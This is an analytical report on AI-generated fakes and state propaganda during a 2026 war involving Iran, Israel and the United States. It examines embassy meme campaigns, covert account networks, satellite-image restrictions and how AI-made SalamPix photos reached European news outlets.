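Governments on every side of the 2026 war published AI-made material. Iran, the Gulf states and American satellite companies also kept many real pictures of the war from the public. Both probably added to the number of AI fakes, but neither looks like a main cause. Much of what the governments posted was old footage or open propaganda, and the Gaza war had already shown that a shortage of real pictures doesn't necessarily lead people to use AI.

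### The schoolbag from Minab

On 28 February, the day of the strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag on X. Iranian authorities said the strike had killed around 170 people, most of them children, and early investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. EBU Spotlight reports that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE ran the picture through Google's SynthID detector, which showed that it was made with Google's AI.

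The embassy did not need to invent evidence, because eyewitness videos soon helped journalists locate the school and real photographs of the graves followed within days. In a PolitiFact article on Iran's influence operations (Tuquero, 2026), Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group Witness said that exposing such fakes "now provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred".

Ordinary users did the same as the embassy. Full Fact traced a widely shared AI image of the Minab funeral to an account that said it had posted the picture as a symbol. Both pictures would count equally in a tally of AI fakes, although only the embassy's came from a government.

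Most of what Iran's diplomats posted was less solemn. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) describes it as "shitposting" (crude, provocative posts meant to get a reaction). One AI video showed Jesus slapping Donald Trump. According to Decode39, about 150 diplomatic and government accounts published 40,000 posts in the first 50 days of the war, up from roughly 10,500 before, and their views rose from 55 million to 896 million. That works out to about 22,400 views per post, up from about 5,200.

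ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives a lower total of nearly 600 million views by 10 May, but for only 98 embassy and consulate accounts. Both totals cover everything the accounts posted, including jokes and ordinary statements. Neither measures how many people saw an AI fake from an Iranian embassy.

### Was Tehran directing the fakes?

The best evidence for central direction is a network of about 60 accounts that researchers at Clemson University linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Their owners posed as, for example, Latina women in Texas or supporters of Scottish independence. After the first strikes they all switched to praising the Iranian government, within 24 hours according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). That is hard to explain without a common instruction. But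 60 accounts are a tiny part of the flood of fakes, and AI fakes were only some of what they posted.

Cyabra also infers a centralised operation from synchronised posting, reused videos and fixed groups of hashtags. Hundreds of the videos of American funerals and weeping soldiers seem to have come from two or three sets of instructions. But a business could easily produce the same patterns. The man in Pakistan who ran 31 hacked accounts, for example, would also have had reason to reuse his material and post it from all of them at once.

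There is more evidence that Iranian state media spread AI fakes than that they made them. NewsGuard found that Iranian outlets were using more AI-altered images, many of them created by people outside Iran (Lahiri, 2026, *Iran's state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*). Iranian embassies also amplified the two networks with a billion views, according to ADL. In March, Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and pages that it linked to Iran, but said it hadn't seen new campaigns about the war. Such campaigns take time to set up, so some may have appeared later.

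Recorded Future is inconsistent about the Iranian state's role in the fakes. It writes that Tehran used AI images to exaggerate its military success, and lists well-known fakes of Tel Aviv and captured American soldiers as examples. But in a separate note, which fits the evidence better, it acknowledges that attributing the most viral AI content to the Iranian state "remains uncertain".

Iranian state media didn't depend on AI for false stories. *Iran's Information War* (Factnameh, 2026) reviewed the last nine days of March and named recycled footage as a main pattern. One video, said to show an American F-16 shot down over the UAE, showed an Indian jet crashing at the Dubai air show in November 2025. State media also presented a black-painted, Russian-made drone as a captured American one. Another video used AI to turn a small laundry-room fire on the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford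 into a huge blaze. Other false claims were made without images. A Revolutionary Guards spokesman said that 650 American troops had been killed or wounded in two days, while the US military reported six deaths.

Other fakes were aimed at an audience of Iran's opponents. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* describes an AI video of a Revolutionary Guard hurrying his family into a car, and another of masked men, supposedly fleeing to Afghanistan, holding up passports with unreadable text. The videos' makers are unknown.

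### Israel and the United States

On the second day of the war, Netanyahu released a video in AI-generated Farsi urging Iranians to rise up and not to "miss this opportunity". Ynet's *Netanyahu addresses Iranians in Persian via AI* reported that the voice was artificial. The message was his own, so the video is closer to dubbing than to the deepfake in which Zelensky appeared to surrender, though a viewer could easily have thought Netanyahu spoke Farsi.

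The best-documented covert campaign on Israel's side dates from the June 2025 war. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a Citizen Lab investigation, describes more than 50 fake X accounts that called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025.

At 12:05 Tehran time on 23 June, one of these accounts posted the AI video of Evin prison's gates exploding, which Israel's foreign minister later shared. Human Rights Watch had established that the strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18, so the fake appeared while they were still under way. The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find appeared a minute after the fake. Other accounts in the network then wrote that the area was safe and told people to go and free the prisoners.

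Fittarelli and colleagues think the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. The timing suggests that the operators knew about the strike in advance, although the researchers accept that a professional team might conceivably have made the video at short notice. The operators also posted mostly during Middle Eastern working hours. The researchers consider an American agency less likely and any other government unlikely, but they couldn't prove who was responsible.

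The network's own audience was small. Its posts urging people to go to the prison got almost no response, apart from one with 46,000 views. The video of the gates did much better because international news outlets believed it. The operators also used older methods, such as cropping other people's protest videos and claiming to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods.

L'Orient Today describes another investigation, which found about 50 fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, in an Israeli-funded campaign for Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of an Israeli network in the 2026 war, but covert campaigns can take months to expose, and some may never be exposed.

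The White House made its videos mostly without AI, mixing real footage of strikes with scenes from films and video games. One, titled "Justice the American Way", used clips from *Iron Man*, *Gladiator* and *Top Gun* and had more than 64 million views on X after two weeks, according to PBS. The AI clip of the collapsing Burj Khalifa had about a fifth as many when it received its Community Note. Critics quoted by Newsday, including a senior Catholic cleric, objected that the White House videos trivialised the war. That is a different complaint from deception, because the film scenes were obviously fictional.

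### Lego figures in the totals

Iran's best-known AI propaganda was just as open. Explosive Media, a group that says it is independent, began in June 2025 with Farsi videos that used human presenters and drew few viewers. On 7 March 2026 it switched to English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures, according to RRM Canada (2026), a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign disinformation. Russian and Iranian state media accounts promoted the first of these videos within 12 hours, and views rose quickly.

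A representative of the group told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", RTÉ reports. Tasnim, a news agency controlled by the Revolutionary Guards, reposted the videos almost immediately. Recorded Future concludes that the state probably backed and approved the messages even if it didn't make the videos. With AI, the group could finish a two-minute film in about a day.

These clips are unlikely to have raised the counts of fact-checks by much, because fact-checkers have little reason to debunk a video of a Lego president. They could well have affected other measures, since a Community Note might point out that a clip is AI-made, and a total for "AI content" or "pro-Iranian content" may include every view of it. They may also have shaped researchers' impressions, because someone whose feed is full of AI videos about Iran will feel that AI is everywhere, whether or not the videos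 deceive anyone.

The same problem affects the comparison with Gaza. In May 2024 people shared an AI image of a tent camp with the words "All Eyes on Rafah" more than 47 million times, according to Alimardani and Gregory. It was an obviously artificial campaign picture, so it isn't an AI fake under this report's definition. If the Lego videos are added to the 2026 total, that image should also be added to Gaza's.

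### What states had done before

Governments and groups linked to them had already used AI to deceive people in the earlier wars, as with NTV's fake Danilov interview, the downed F-35 shown on Iranian state television and the Evin video. In December 2023 Iranian hackers interrupted streaming services in the UAE, Britain and Canada with a broadcast about Gaza presented by an AI-generated newsreader. EDMO notes that in June 2025 The Tehran Times left its "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video online even after it received a Community Note.

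States on both sides were therefore already sharing AI fakes by June 2025. The clearest change in 2026 was the amount of open propaganda, especially from Iran's embassies. This propaganda could explain why the war looked so different online, but not why a slightly higher share of fact-checks involved AI.

### Where the real pictures went

On the first day of the 2026 war, internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% compared with the previous week, according to the web company Cloudflare. The shutdown was still in place at the end of March. On 10 March a government spokesperson said access would go to "those who can carry our voice further". Iran also banned people from filming or photographing strikes and their aftermath, so many of the pictures that got out came from photographers with special licences. In the June 2025 war, the near-total blackout began only on the sixth day, and some connections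 were back by 21 June.

Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian attacks, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). The UAE already had strict rules about posts that could harm public order or the state's reputation. Some German influencers in Dubai said they had deleted material because they weren't sure what they could publish. In June 2025, Israel had asked people not to share pictures of where missiles had landed.

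Satellite pictures became scarce more gradually. On 6 March, Planet Labs, a Californian company that can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, announced a four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely at the request of the US government (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). It also withheld pictures taken since about 9 March.

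Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies had said in March that they weren't acting on government orders, The Decoder reported. Early in the war, Vantor released some pictures to the press, mostly of damage in Iran. Damage to American bases was harder to see, which left room for fakes of strikes there, where Iran's supporters wanted to show success.

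But the timing doesn't clearly link the fakes to the limits on satellite images. The Tehran Times posted its altered satellite picture almost a week before Planet's first delay. After the indefinite stop, the AI share of EDMO's fact-checks fell from 20% in March to 14% in April. The ceasefire began four days after the stop and may have contributed to the fall, so the missing images could still have had an effect.

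### Does a shortage of footage predict AI fakes?

| War | Real footage in the first weeks | AI share of fact-checks on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022 | Plentiful; most people stayed online and foreign reporters could work there | No count, but probably very low |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Foreign reporters kept out; satellite companies limited or delayed images | At most 3% at BOOM |
| Israel–Iran, June 2025 | Iran mostly offline from the sixth day; Israel discouraged pictures of impact sites | About 20% |
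| Iran, 2026 | Iran offline from the first day; filming bans, Gulf detentions and satellite limits | About 25% |

Both wars with Iran had serious restrictions and many AI fakes, but good video generators were also available by then, so either the restrictions or the generators could explain the fakes. The war in Gaza helps separate the two explanations, because AI fakes were rare in its first month even though Israel kept foreign reporters out and Planet and Maxar limited their satellite images.

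Gaza is an imperfect test of whether a shortage of real footage adds to the number of fakes, because Palestinian journalists and residents filmed a great deal despite the lack of foreign reporters. Iran's internet shutdown affected ordinary people with phones, so the shortage there was much more complete.

When good AI tools are available, AI fakes can be common even without a shortage of real footage. AI's share of EDMO's fact-checks was already as high in January 2026 as in March, and many of January's fakes concerned events in the United States and the EU, where people could film and post freely.

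A shortage of real footage can't explain fakes of events that never happened, such as the collapse of the Burj Khalifa or the sinking of an American aircraft carrier, but it could explain fakes of real events. For example, Iran's supporters shared an AI image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, and ASL19 reports that satellite images later confirmed a strike on the site. The antenna in the fake was the wrong shape and stood on the ground instead of on a building. Someone may have made the fake because no real picture was available yet.

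Fake official warnings may depend directly on a blackout. During the June 2025 war, AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside Israel's real evacuation warnings, according to Alimardani and Rigot. People without internet access had few ways to check which were real. Fact-checkers abroad probably missed many of the fakes.

The shortage probably affected verification more than the number of fakes. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, and even Planet's initial four-day delay in releasing images was too long for that. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute that the restrictions "significantly delayed" verification. Reporters did find alternatives, such as when the Washington Post identified 217 damaged structures at 15 US military sites by comparing satellite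 pictures released by Iran with older Planet images and low-resolution European ones. But that took weeks, and most people see a viral post within hours.

Restrictions also made people doubt genuine pictures. In late March, Persian-language users claimed that widely shared photos of wounded civilians showed actors in make-up. Factnameh found no evidence of this, but thought the claims were more believable because the filming ban allowed only approved photographers to work.

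### How SalamPix got into the news

Newsrooms also needed pictures from Iran, and some of them bought fakes. SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, sent its pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them to the German databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, and to the Dutch news agency ANP. From there they reached Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, DW and others.

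Each company trusted the one before it. ANP receives around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, so it vets its suppliers rather than every picture, according to Kaptur, a website about the photography business. DW was receiving an average of 140,000 agency images a day in 2026. German courts generally let publishers rely on material from recognised agencies unless the publishers have a concrete reason to doubt it.

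After the Belgian agency Belga warned in early March that something was wrong, ANP checked the files and found several signs of manipulation. It removed everything from SalamPix, about 1,000 pictures, though not necessarily all were fake. ANP then alerted the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the suspect images. Der Spiegel had the forensics company Neuramancer examine five pictures. Neuramancer judged three to be probably AI-generated and found traces of the AI image tool Flux 2 in a fourth. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists an aerial photo of an Iranian aircraft carrier among the five.

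An Iranian photographer later admitted supplying pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from. This links some of the material to the state, but doesn't show that the Guards made the AI images or meant them to reach Der Spiegel. The Guards had fooled news agencies before generative AI was available. In 2008 they added a fourth missile to a photo of a launch, and Agence France-Presse distributed it.

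DW found that it had also used SalamPix pictures, so it removed them and added corrections. One showed a supposed missile strike in Tehran, with yellow cars in the foreground and meaningless writing on a wall. Another showed an armed man in January 2026, wearing mismatched shoes.

This is probably the clearest case in which a shortage of real footage helped AI fakes, because editors wanted pictures from a country where few photographers could work. Kaptur argues that the system still worked, since the agencies found the fakes and withdrew them. That seems generous, because DW also found deformed hands and a distorted face in a SalamPix picture of a protest in Mahabad, dated November 2022, more than three years before anyone warned about the fakes.
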